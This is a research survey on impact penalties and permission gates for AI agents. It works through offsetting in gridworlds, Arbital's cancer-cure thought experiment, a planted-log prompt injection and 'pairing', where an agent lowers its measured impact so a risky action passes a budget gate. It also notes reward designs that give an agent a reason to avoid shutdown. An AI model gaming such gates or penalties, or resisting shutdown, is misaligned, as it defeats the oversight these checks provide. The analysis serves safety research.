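# Offsetting under impact penalties and under permission gates for AI agents

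## Impact penalties and permission gates

Impact penalties and permission gates are two ways to limit how much an AI agent changes the world while it carries out a task. An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent has changed its environment. A permission gate is a check outside the agent that allows an action, refuses it or escalates it to a person before the action takes effect. Impact penalties come from research on small simulated worlds, whereas gates are common in the commercial agents that now write code, send email and make purchases.

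In the simulated worlds, researchers found a flaw they named offsetting. An agent may finish its task and then cancel the effects of its own earlier actions, because cancelling them lowers the penalty. A gate that measures impact might lead to similar behaviour, depending on the details of how the penalty and the gate work.

### How an impact penalty works

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make choices by trial and error from a numerical score. A state is a description of the world at one moment, and an action is something the agent does, such as moving one step left. The reward is the number the agent receives after an action, and the policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training pushes the policy towards the highest total reward over time, with later rewards counting slightly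 less than earlier ones. If the designer leaves some kind of damage out of the reward, the agent loses no reward for causing it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the problem with a vase and an omelette. In the first case an agent must get from one point to another as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second it must make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but the broken vase is a side effect that a short detour would avoid, and the broken eggs are part of the job. A flat ban on irreversible change would save the vase and rule out the omelette too, however large the reward for making it. So the penalty puts a price on change instead. At every time step the agent receives

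$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is the state against which the designer measures the agent's impact. The deviation measure $d$ quantifies the difference between $s_{t+1}$ and $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

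Suppose the agent is penalised only once for each breakage. Walking through the vase saves a step worth 1 point and causes a deviation of 2, while making the omelette earns 50 points and causes a deviation of 4 because eggs are broken. The agent spares the vase if $2\beta$ is more than 1 and makes the omelette if $4\beta$ is less than 50, so any $\beta$ between 0.5 and 12.5 gives the behaviour the designer wants. Below that range the agent breaks the vase, and above it the agent doesn't make the omelette. The formula separates side effects from intended effects only by how much reward the task gives for them, so the agent would still take a harmful shortcut if the reward were large enough.

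Designers can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. The starting state is the obvious baseline, but it penalizes the agent for changes caused by other people and processes. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With the starting state as baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing since the start. It removes the motive to take the dish, since the customer would have eaten it anyway, but it is also the baseline that produces offsetting. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent taken its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its last one.

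A simple deviation measure is unreachability, $1 - R(s; s')$. The reachability $R$ equals 1 if the agent is already in the baseline state, shrinks with the number of steps it needs to get back there, and is 0 if no way back exists. Any irreversible act then scores the maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more for free. To fix this the paper introduces relative reachability:

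$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

This is the average, over all states $x$ in $S$, of the reachability that the agent has lost compared with the baseline. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. Because of the $\max$, a gain in the reachability of one state does not offset a loss in that of another.

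### The path of a gated tool call

A commercial agent is usually a large language model, a program that produces text, connected to tools. The model cannot delete a file by itself. It writes a structured request, called a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out, so a check can be placed between the two steps. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations.

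Anthropic documents the permission gate in its coding agent, Claude Code, in enough detail to trace a single call. Suppose the agent is repairing a failing build and proposes a shell command that deletes a folder of old build files inside the project. Hooks, small programs supplied by the operator, run first, and any of them can deny the call. Claude Code then checks the deny rules and refuses the call if one matches, even if a hook has approved it. If an ask rule matches, the call normally goes to the operator's callback, a function that can ask a person to decide. If no ask rule matches, the session's permission mode applies. A mode that accepts file edits allows this deletion because the folder is inside the project. In the default mode, Claude Code checks the allow rules next. If one matches, the command runs; otherwise, the callback decides. No allow rule can approve a command that Claude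 Code recognises as deleting something critical, such as the user's home directory.

When a user refuses permission and adds a comment, Anthropic's software passes the comment to the model as the reason, and the model continues working, perhaps with a different approach. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so instructions in the prompt can change what the agent attempts but not what the software permits.

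### Single calls, running budgets and risk scores

A check on individual calls can approve every step of a harmful sequence. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted log entry that induces an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent is allowed to restart the service, so each call passes, but the repeated restarts keep the service down. The framework therefore sets some limits per call (at most $200 per transfer) and others across the whole task (at most three emails). It also tracks the number of tool calls, the number of calls that write or execute something, and the amount of text the model has processed. The threshold for each is the 95th percentile of harmless past runs of similar tasks. When a call would cross a threshold, the framework holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. On DTap, the hardest of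 four security benchmarks, the framework cut the average share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. However, these counts are only a rough measure of harm, because a write call that fixes a typo counts the same as one that empties a database.

A gate can instead keep a running budget and count each action's likely consequences against it. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents, each free to place orders of up to $50,000, for a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. When a price alert made many of them buy at once, checks on individual calls approved every order, and the company's exposure reached 2.4 times its tolerance on average. Under the budget, the gate makes a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any cancellation or recovery, and adds it to a running total before each order goes out. It denies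 or escalates any order that would push the total over the limit. When the estimates were correct, exposure stayed within the limit in all 300 runs, but it could still exceed the limit if orders were mislabelled or losses occurred together. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a similar budget for military agents. Each tool call gets a rating from 0, for a database query, to 1, for transmitting a weapons release, and when the ratings add up to a total set by the commander, the agent must stop until a human re-authorises it.

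A risk score reduces several features of a call to one number, which the gate compares with a threshold. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests weighing the type of action, the sensitivity of the resource, any influence from untrusted content, the chain of delegation and departures from usual behaviour. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose dividing the trust that the agent's current beliefs and intentions deserve by the destructive potential of the action. The action runs if this ratio is above an upper threshold, the gate refuses it if the ratio is below a lower one, and a person decides in between. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) describes a system that sends a request to a human security officer if the request's combined risk or the scoring model's uncertainty is too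 high. A gate can use a score for one call and then discard it, or count it towards a running budget.

### How common runtime approval is

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems could pause during a task to get a person's approval. Only setting boundaries, such as permitted folders or networks, was more common, at sixteen systems. Fourteen used written policies. The counts are based on public documentation, and one researcher coded most of the material alone, with spot checks from a second.

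Permission gates differ in what triggers them. Some systems pause at every action by default. Others let the agent work inside a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace, and pause only when a call would cross its boundary. Many check the call against known dangerous commands or user-written rules, and Microsoft's agent framework supports escalation when the agent's confidence drops too low. Estimated risk is the trigger closest to a limit on measured impact, but Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether deployed systems use it. They credit the code editor Cursor with a high-risk trigger and also report that no production system has adopted risk-adaptive screening. Either way, deployed gates rarely used measured risk in April.

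Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August a classifier, a second model that reviews tool calls, would replace most approval prompts on several subscription plans. The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After it blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of the old prompts. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and testers with no real project at stake may have clicked more carelessly than owners would. The classifier judges the consequences of one call at a time, and the only running totals Anthropic describes are counts of blocked calls.

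### Why gates came to measure consequences

The older approach in computer security is least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its job needs. Someone has to list those permissions in advance, which nobody can do for an open-ended task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that holds a broad GitHub access token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but the token gives it about forty tools, sixteen of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. A narrower token would suit that task but not the next one, fixing a broken build, which needs write access. Wang and colleagues point out that the permissions an agent needs also change within a task, because new sub-goals appear and the agent replans. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic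 Computing* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the language model itself, which can behave like any program and so has no fixed function from which to derive a list of permissions.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide in advance, for every agent, whether it will ever attempt something outside a fixed set of permissions. But a gate can refuse forbidden calls as they come up without predicting them, so the proof is a weaker objection to fixed permissions than they claim. It is still hard to know which permissions to include in the fixed set.

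*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) disputes even that. It argues that because an agent's task arrives as text, software can compute the permissions when someone assigns the task, and an agent can't misuse a credential it never received. That seems right where the request reveals what the task needs. It helps less if the agent learns halfway through that the fault lies in another repository. Even a perfect list of permissions would limit the kinds of action an agent can take but not the amount, so an agent allowed to restart a service could restart it five hundred times.

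Access-control researchers already had a way to limit total risk. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed requiring risk tokens for access to classified documents, with more tokens for riskier access. Such schemes saw little use among human employees. Du and colleagues revive the idea for agents. They argue that restricting an agent's actions reduces its usefulness too much in complex, open-ended tasks, whereas limiting accumulated risk lets it choose its own route. Parkinson and colleagues propose a budget for authority itself but have not yet tested it.

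Under a running limit, an agent's headroom is the impact it may still cause before it reaches the limit. Some designs let the agent regain headroom. Mohammadi's ledger refunds a charge after successful compensation, while in *Bounded Agents* (2026) the amount used can only grow. Suppose the limit is 10 points, the agent has used 8, and a risky action would add 5. The gate refuses it. But if the agent first takes a compensating action, one that lowers the measured impact of something it did earlier, and brings the total down to 4, the same risky action passes at 9. Choosing a compensating action for that purpose is pairing. The gate would record the same total whether the compensating action had removed a real danger or had only changed the number, so a limit on measured impact may encourage an agent to lower the measurement without reducing the danger.

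## Why a penalty measured against inaction rewards undoing the task

The standard example of offsetting involves a vase on a moving conveyor belt. If nobody touches the vase, it falls off the end of the belt and breaks. The agent's task is to take the vase off the belt, which earns it a reward. Krakovna and colleagues built this world in 2018 as a counterpart to their sushi restaurant, which has the same belt and available moves but gives no reward for moving the object. The inaction baseline had stopped the agent from taking the customer's sushi, but in the vase world an agent with the same baseline could take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back to break.

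### The vase example step by step

If the agent had never acted, the vase would have fallen off the end of the belt and broken. If the agent rescues it, the vase stands intact beside the belt. The designer wanted this difference, but the deviation measure counts it like any other. Because the difference lasts, the agent loses reward on every step until the episode (one run of the task) ends.

Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, the rescue earns 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point on every later step when the vase's condition differs from what it would have been without the agent. The agent takes the vase off the belt at step 2. If it then leaves the vase alone, it loses a point on each step from 3 to 20 and finishes with 50 − 18 = 32. If it puts the vase back and the penalty stops after two steps, it finishes with about 50 − 2 = 48, depending on how soon the vase falls. An agent that never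 touches the vase finishes with 0. The agent therefore scores highest by rescuing the vase and then destroying it.

A designer might hope to fix this by changing the size of the penalty. Let $p$ be the number of points the agent loses per step. The three plans are then worth:

$$\text{rescue and keep: } 50 - 18p \qquad \text{rescue and return: } 50 - 2p \qquad \text{do nothing: } 0$$

Returning the vase beats keeping it safe for every positive $p$, so keeping it safe can be the best plan only when the penalty is zero. Returning it also beats doing nothing when $p$ is below 25, so the agent offsets below that value and ignores the vase above it. In the earlier example of the vase and the omelette, a wide range of $\beta$ gave the behaviour the designer wanted, but no such range exists here.

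The agent collects the same 50 points whether it keeps the vase or returns it, and the two plans are identical until the return, so the choice between them depends only on the penalties that follow. Giving less weight to later steps, as reinforcement learning usually does, shrinks the 16-point gap between 32 and 48 but cannot reverse it.

### What the incentive depends on

In this example, the agent gains by returning the vase only if the designer rewards the rescue once and never takes the reward back. Suppose the agent instead earned 3 points for every step on which the vase was safe, and still lost 1 to the penalty. It would earn 36 points by keeping the vase for 18 steps, but only 4 by returning it after two. Deducting the original 50 points when the vase breaks would also remove the incentive to return it, since an agent that did so would finish with about −2.

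For offsetting to raise the agent's score, the penalty must also still apply after the agent has collected the reward. If the agent lost 1 point only at the moment of the rescue, it would finish with 49 by keeping the vase. Returning the vase would be a new change with its own penalty, so that plan would score at most 48. The stepwise inaction baseline works this way. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so a safe vase no longer counts as a deviation (this also discourages clean-up that a designer would want). But the penalty doesn't have to recur at every step to reward offsetting. A single penalty at step 20, based on the difference between the final state and the inaction baseline, would also reward an agent for putting the vase back before then.

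To offset, the agent must be able to bring the world back to the baseline. The rescue is reversible in this sense, even though breaking a vase is about as irreversible as anything in these simulations. If the agent could not reach the vase after rescuing it, it could only choose between keeping it and doing nothing, and it would rescue the vase for any $p$ below about 2.8. Returning the vase must also be quick and take little effort. It saves 16 points in the example, so the agent would leave the vase where it was if returning it took 20 points' worth of effort, or if the rescue came on the last step of the episode.

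Finally, the deviation measure has to give the intact vase a value above zero. A plain distance between states does, because it is the same from broken to intact as from intact to broken. Krakovna and colleagues point out that any symmetric measure penalizes the agent as much for preventing an accident as for causing it, which is a serious defect if the agent's job is to prevent accidents.

### Measures that count only lost options

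Relative reachability is not symmetric, because it charges the agent for lost options and not for gained ones.

A simplified version of the world has three states: the vase is on the belt, off the belt or broken. Once enough time has passed for the vase to have fallen, the baseline is the broken state, from which no other state can be reached. An agent that has rescued the vase can reach all three states, including the broken one, because it can put the vase back and wait. It has lost no options relative to the baseline, so the deviation is 0 and the rescue incurs no penalty to offset.

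This result holds for undiscounted reachability, which is 1 if the agent can ever get to a state and 0 if it can't. Discounted reachability equals $\gamma_r^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps to the state and $\gamma_r$ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose that $\gamma_r$ is 0.99 and that breaking the rescued vase would take three steps. The reachability of the broken state is then $0.99^3$, or about 0.970, after the rescue, compared with 1 in the baseline. Averaged over the three states, the deviation is

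$$\frac{1 - 0.970}{3} \approx 0.01$$

The penalty is small, but it recurs at every step. If moving doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent gains by undoing the rescue to end the penalty, because it keeps the reward it has already earned for the rescue.

The problem also returns if the designer penalises gains as well as losses by using the absolute value of each difference. Even with undiscounted reachability, the rescued vase then makes two additional states reachable, so the deviation rises from 0 to 2/3. Designers have a serious reason to penalise gains, because an agent that avoids being switched off also gains options, and a measure that counts only losses would not discourage this. But penalising gains while keeping the inaction baseline also gives the agent an incentive to offset.

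### The first experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the vase world with tabular Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates of how much total reward each action in each state will lead to, and corrects them by trial and error. The belt moved one cell to the right after each of the agent's actions. The agent received 50 points for pushing the vase off the belt, which it could do by stepping down into the vase's cell. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and the agent lost no points for moving. The researchers also kept a score, hidden from the agent, that was 50 if the vase was intact and 0 if it was broken.

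The 2018 version of the paper compared three kinds of penalty, averaging over five runs. One was a distance that summed the differences in the positions of the agent and the vase. With the inaction baseline, this penalty led to a hidden score of 0. For $\beta$ below a certain threshold, the agent took the vase off and put it back, and for higher values it left the vase alone. As expected from the arithmetic above, there was no range of successful rescues between these two outcomes. A variant that measured only the position of the vase had much the same effect, so the agent's own movements were not the cause.

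Undiscounted relative reachability with the same baseline kept the vase safe. Every penalty measured against the starting state also kept it safe, because the vase is intact in that state. But that baseline also made agents take the sushi from the belt. The paper called the new behaviour "overcompensation" and noted that discounted relative reachability might produce it too, with a steep discount and long episodes.

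The 2019 revision separated the choices more carefully by combining the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines with several deviation measures. It ran the learning process with 20 random seeds and searched over a grid of values for the weight $\beta$. A seed fixes the random choices an agent makes as it explores, so repeating the experiment with different seeds guards against a lucky or unlucky run. Agents offset under the inaction baseline when the deviation measure was discounted or penalised gained options. As before, they did not offset when the measure was undiscounted and counted only losses. The search over $\beta$ rules out the objection that the researchers had picked a bad weight.

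In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna described an earlier version of the vase world in which the agent could earn the reward repeatedly. It learned to push the vase off the belt, put it back and push it off again. She changed the layout so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. The repeated rescues were a different fault from offsetting, since an agent with no impact penalty would also earn more reward from them. After the change, the agent's only reason to return the vase was the penalty.

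### The "Offset" world

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built their own version of the vase world and called it Offset. They were testing a penalty called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of extra goals, which can be random, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i} \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|$$

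Here $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect for extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The formula compares an action with inaction at the same moment, so its baseline is stepwise. The designer hopes that an action that barely affects thirty random goals will also leave alone whatever they care about but forgot to mention.

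In Offset, a vase moves to the right and disappears when it touches the eastern wall. The agent earns 1 point for rescuing the vase by moving down twice. If it then puts the vase back, it incurs a hidden penalty of 2, for a total score of −1. Most of the agents were planners, which had a perfect model of the world and chose the best course of action over the next nine steps. The standard agent and a "model-free" version of AUP used Q-learning instead.

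| Agent | Baseline | Changes that count | Result in Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | none | keeps the vase |
| AUP | stepwise inaction | gains and losses | keeps the vase |
| Model-free AUP | stepwise inaction | gains and losses | keeps the vase |
| Decrease AUP | stepwise inaction | losses only | keeps the vase |
| Starting state AUP | starting state | gains and losses | keeps the vase |
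| Inaction AUP | inaction | gains and losses | puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability | inaction | losses only | puts the vase back |

The standard agent, which had no impact penalty, behaved well because it had collected its point and had no reason to touch the vase again. The penalty caused a side effect of the kind it was supposed to prevent. The comparison between AUP and Inaction AUP is the most informative part of the experiment because the two agents differ only in the baseline. Turner and colleagues attribute both failures to the inaction baseline, for the reason given above: the agents put the vase back to avoid a penalty on every remaining step.

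Krakovna and colleagues had expected relative reachability to cause trouble with steep discounts and long episodes. But in Turner and colleagues' tests, it failed even with a very mild discount ($\gamma_r = 0.996$) and episodes of at most 20 steps.

The two papers show that the incentive to offset exists and that quite different algorithms act on it. A Q-learning agent learns to return the vase by trial and error, while a planner works it out in advance. The experiments can't show how often the conditions for offsetting would arise elsewhere, because researchers designed both worlds to bring out this behaviour, and Turner and colleagues adapted theirs from Krakovna's. Both teams also had a perfect simulation of what would have happened without the agent. Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that outside a toy world it isn't clear what "doing nothing" would mean.

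### Earlier statements of the idea

Krakovna credits the comparison with inaction to Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper whose manuscript carries the date 2015. They were concerned with a far more powerful system than a gridworld agent, one that might take over the world's resources in order to make paperclips. Their proposal has the same shape as the later penalties:

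$$U = u - \mu R$$

The function $u$ describes the task, $R$ measures impact, and $\mu$ has the same role as $\beta$. The baseline is the world in which the AI never turns on. In the thought experiment, the AI's activation signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, which gives the baseline world a definite probability.

One measure of $R$ uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The impact is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. An AI that seized control of the world would presumably change many of these facts.

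Armstrong and Levinstein saw that such a penalty could block useful work. If an asteroid is heading for Earth and people ask a low-impact AI to aim a laser at it, the AI will refuse, because a world that survives is very different from one that doesn't. This corresponds to the vase example with $p$ above 25, where the agent does nothing. They propose having two AIs compute one coordinate each. Each AI's objective counts only the possible worlds in which the other is switched off, and in those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate. Each AI can then supply its coordinate and still count as low-impact, but with both coordinates the laser deflects the asteroid.

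One of the paper's measures counts an AI's impact as low if evidence of its activity is hard to detect in a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on. An AI could meet that standard by having little effect, or by having a large effect and erasing the traces before then. The measure therefore seems to encourage something like deflecting the asteroid and then steering it back, though Armstrong and Levinstein neither describe that case nor draw this conclusion.

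*Low impact*, an undated entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the technical explainer website Arbital, explicitly describes offsetting. It defines impact as the expected distance between the outcome of the AI's plan and the outcome of doing nothing. Its example is a very capable AI asked to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. Curing cancer lowers the world's death rate, which is one of the quantities the AI tracks. So the AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual death statistics where they would have been had it done nothing.

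The agent on the conveyor belt undoes the task itself, so the vase ends up broken. The AI in the cancer example leaves the patients cured but kills people, which cancels the benefit that made the cure worth having. A designer could stop the first kind of offsetting by rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, but an equivalent reward for every year without cancer would not protect the people the AI kills.

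Arbital considers an obvious repair, exempting the consequences of a completed task from the penalty. The AI would then have no reason to interfere with the lower death rate, but the exemption would cover far too much. In the entry's other running example, an AI is ordered to paint all cars pink. If it used pink nanomachines that then copied themselves and ate bystanders, that too would be a consequence of the completed task. Separating acceptable consequences, such as people noticing the colour of their cars, from unacceptable ones, such as people being eaten, requires a rule about which consequences are good. Measuring impact was attractive because it seemed to avoid the need for such a rule.

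The entry then considers a rule that doesn't refer to values, under which the AI should produce only the consequences that are typical of its task. For example, most ways of painting a car lead people to notice the new colour, while very few lead to an outbreak of nanomachines. But typical consequences can be bad. People who tell an AI to shut down a nuclear plant want as little radiation as possible, not the usual amount. Arbital leaves the problem open and offers a more modest use for an impact measure, close to a permission gate, in which the effects of a plan are ranked by size so that the AI can ask its operators about the largest.

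### Whether the reward or the penalty is at fault

By 2021 Krakovna had become less enthusiastic about the vase test. She argued on AXRP that its reward function was badly designed, because it rewarded the agent for rescuing the vase but subtracted nothing if the vase later broke. She thought the reward should define what it means to complete the task and the penalty should cover what else to avoid. If the point of the task is an intact vase, the reward should depend on the vase staying intact, so that the agent has no incentive to break it.

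The arithmetic supports her argument in the vase example. Either of the changed rewards described earlier removes the incentive to undo the task, if it is large enough to outweigh the penalty. A reward for moving a vase, whatever happens to it next, also poorly describes what anybody wants.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, replied that the fix may not extend to more ambitious tasks. People want a cure for cancer so that patients can live longer and do things with their lives, and nobody can list all those things in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult. She suggested the designer might reset the baseline when the agent finishes the task, so that the finished state becomes the new point of comparison, but she called the idea "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer.

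Filan's objection seems to be the stronger one for open-ended work. Designers use impact penalties because they can't list everything an agent should leave alone. Listing every result that should last raises some of the same difficulty, although this list is shorter because it covers only one task's effects. For a task like "keep this file in the folder", the list has one item, so Krakovna's fix is enough.

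### Tests in larger systems

The derivation applies to a world of any size, provided that a finished task earns a lasting reward, the penalty applies afterwards, and the agent can restore the baseline. A capable agent would have more ways to restore it. But the known demonstrations date from 2018 and 2019. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied a penalty modelled on AUP to language-model agents, but they compared each action with a default action available at the same moment, so their experiments did not test whether an agent would undo a finished task. A non-exhaustive search found no large-scale tests of offsetting. The claim that a language model under an inaction penalty would put the vase back is therefore still a prediction from the arithmetic.

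## When undoing an effect is what the designer wants

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that designers should want some offsetting, and gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shops. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Closing the door on the way out saves the vase, and it counts as offsetting because it cancels an effect of the agent's own earlier action, just as putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt does.

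### Means and ends

For Krakovna and her co-authors, it matters whether the effect is part of the task's objective. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, and a broken vase is not part of the objective. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), adds that strangers might walk in through the open door, which is not part of the objective either. In the conveyor belt example, by contrast, the objective is an intact vase, so the agent shouldn't undo the rescue.

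Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make nearly the same distinction. They want the agent to offset effects that were instrumental to the task, but not the consequences of completing it.

The two versions disagree about some cases, such as when the agent rescues the vase by setting it down in a walkway, where people trip over it. The obstruction is a consequence of the finished rescue but not part of its purpose. Krakovna's version lets the agent clear the walkway, while Lindner's, read literally, doesn't. Krakovna's version seems closer to what a designer would want, but it requires knowing the task's purpose as well as its effects.

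### Why the stepwise baseline removes both kinds

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the penalty would apply at most once to each action and never to doing nothing.

The stepwise baseline solves the problem on the conveyor belt, where Krakovna and colleagues found no offsetting under any penalty that used it. But it ignores the agent's past actions, so the comparison is the same whether the agent or somebody else opened the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing would leave it open, so the agent gains nothing by closing it.

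*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline, for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave.

### Paying once for the open door

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline also fails to penalize delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that last step, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

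Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and what happens if it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

With rollouts, the agent in the house is penalized as soon as it opens the door, because the wind breaks the vase in one simulated future and not in the other. On the next step, if the agent walks on, the vase breaks in both futures, so walking on adds no penalty. Saving the vase would not reduce the penalty the agent has already received.

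Suppose reaching the store earns 10 points, a broken vase counts as a deviation of 4, and closing the door takes 1 point's worth of effort. Ignoring all other differences, the plans are worth:

| Plan | Stepwise, losses only | Stepwise, gains and losses | Inaction, measured once at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Close the door | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

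The agent closes the door only under the inaction baseline. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the stepwise baseline penalises the agent a second time when it closes the door, because this saves a vase that would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

The penalty can also keep the agent at home unnecessarily. If the trip were worth only 3 points, an agent with the stepwise baseline would never leave, even though it could go out, close the door and do no harm.

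Lindner and colleagues trace this kind of error to the simulation, in which the agent freezes after one action, so an agent that jumps, for instance, can't prepare for its landing. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next. With a measure that counts only losses, opening the door with a plan to close it would then incur no penalty, and the trip would be worth 9. But once the door is open, there is again no penalty for walking on, and closing the door still takes effort. An agent that reconsidered its plan at that point would leave the door open.

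### The red light

Krakovna's post gives a second example, in which the delayed effect is much worse. An agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B. After the agent accelerates, the car keeps its speed unless the agent acts again. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing.

The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and that penalty is the same whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty, and stopping would probably add one. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a parked car and an unhurt pedestrian, which gives the agent a reason to brake.

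Braking offsets the acceleration, and the agent can't do the task properly without braking. The inaction baseline encourages braking but may also encourage unwanted offsetting on the same trip. If the designer rewards arrival once and the deviation measure counts the car's position, the agent gains by driving back to A after it arrives.

Doing nothing can also be an unsafe standard. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway is likely to crash if its driver stops acting. The inaction baseline is also likely to include a crash if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

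Armstrong (2020), in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, found a fault in impact penalties that changing the baseline doesn't fix. A robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and the penalty depends on how its moves affect its ability to reach a red one. The direct route takes eight moves but incurs a larger penalty than a detour of forty-six moves. If the robot can temporarily block its own moves towards the red button, which it would never have made anyway, it incurs one penalty for doing so and then takes the direct route without further penalty. Armstrong argues that the inaction and starting-state baselines also have this fault, because they too let an agent gain by restricting what it could do later.

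### Rewarding the finished state

Krakovna's post proposes the fix she later defended on AXRP. The designer keeps the inaction baseline, which permits all offsetting, and rewards every state in which the task remains done, so that offsetting doesn't defeat the task's purpose.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. One is that the finished state may have harmful side effects of its own, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept them. In the vase example, the agent loses 1 point per step while the vase is safe, so the reward for keeping it safe must be above 1 point per step. Suppose the only way to keep the vase safe is to jam the belt and hold up everyone else's goods, which raises the penalty from 1 to 2.5 points per step. The agent leaves the belt running if the reward is 2 points per step, but jams it if the designer raises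 the reward to 3 to be sure of saving the vase.

The door example leaves more room for error in setting the reward. Suppose the agent earns a reward for each step it spends at the store, closing the door delays it by one step, and it would be penalized 1 point on each of 15 steps for a broken vase. It closes the door as long as the reward is below 15 points per step. The objection therefore matters most when the harm is inseparable from the finished state, and less when the agent can avoid the harm by giving up little reward, since a wide range of rewards then works.

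They also object that many tasks have no finished state to reward. This objection does not apply to the two toy examples, where a designer can easily specify "vase intact" or "agent at the store". It does apply to a case they discuss elsewhere in the paper, in which an AI system runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to the production rate, because production there has no end point.

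Their remaining objection is that an agent which keeps earning rewards after it finishes its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. If the agent earns 3 points per step for the safe vase and loses 1 to the penalty, it would lose 30 points by being switched off with 15 steps left. An agent that earns a reward for every step at the store would also lose by being switched off. With a single reward for the rescue, the agent would have nothing more to earn. The designer could stop the rewards sooner, but if the penalty continued after that, the agent would again gain by putting the vase back. So the rewards have to last as long as the penalty does, and the agent has a reason to stay switched on throughout.

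This seems to be the most serious of the three objections because it applies even when the designer has described the finished state perfectly. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is "still an unsolved problem" and call for a new baseline.

### Restarting the baseline

For designers who can't reward the finished state, Krakovna's post describes the baseline reset that she later mentioned on AXRP. The designer restarts the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a task reward, so the comparison is then with a world in which the agent does nothing after that reward. In the comments, Krakovna corrected a summary that had treated the rewarded state as the new baseline. A fixed state would have the same fault as the starting-state baseline.

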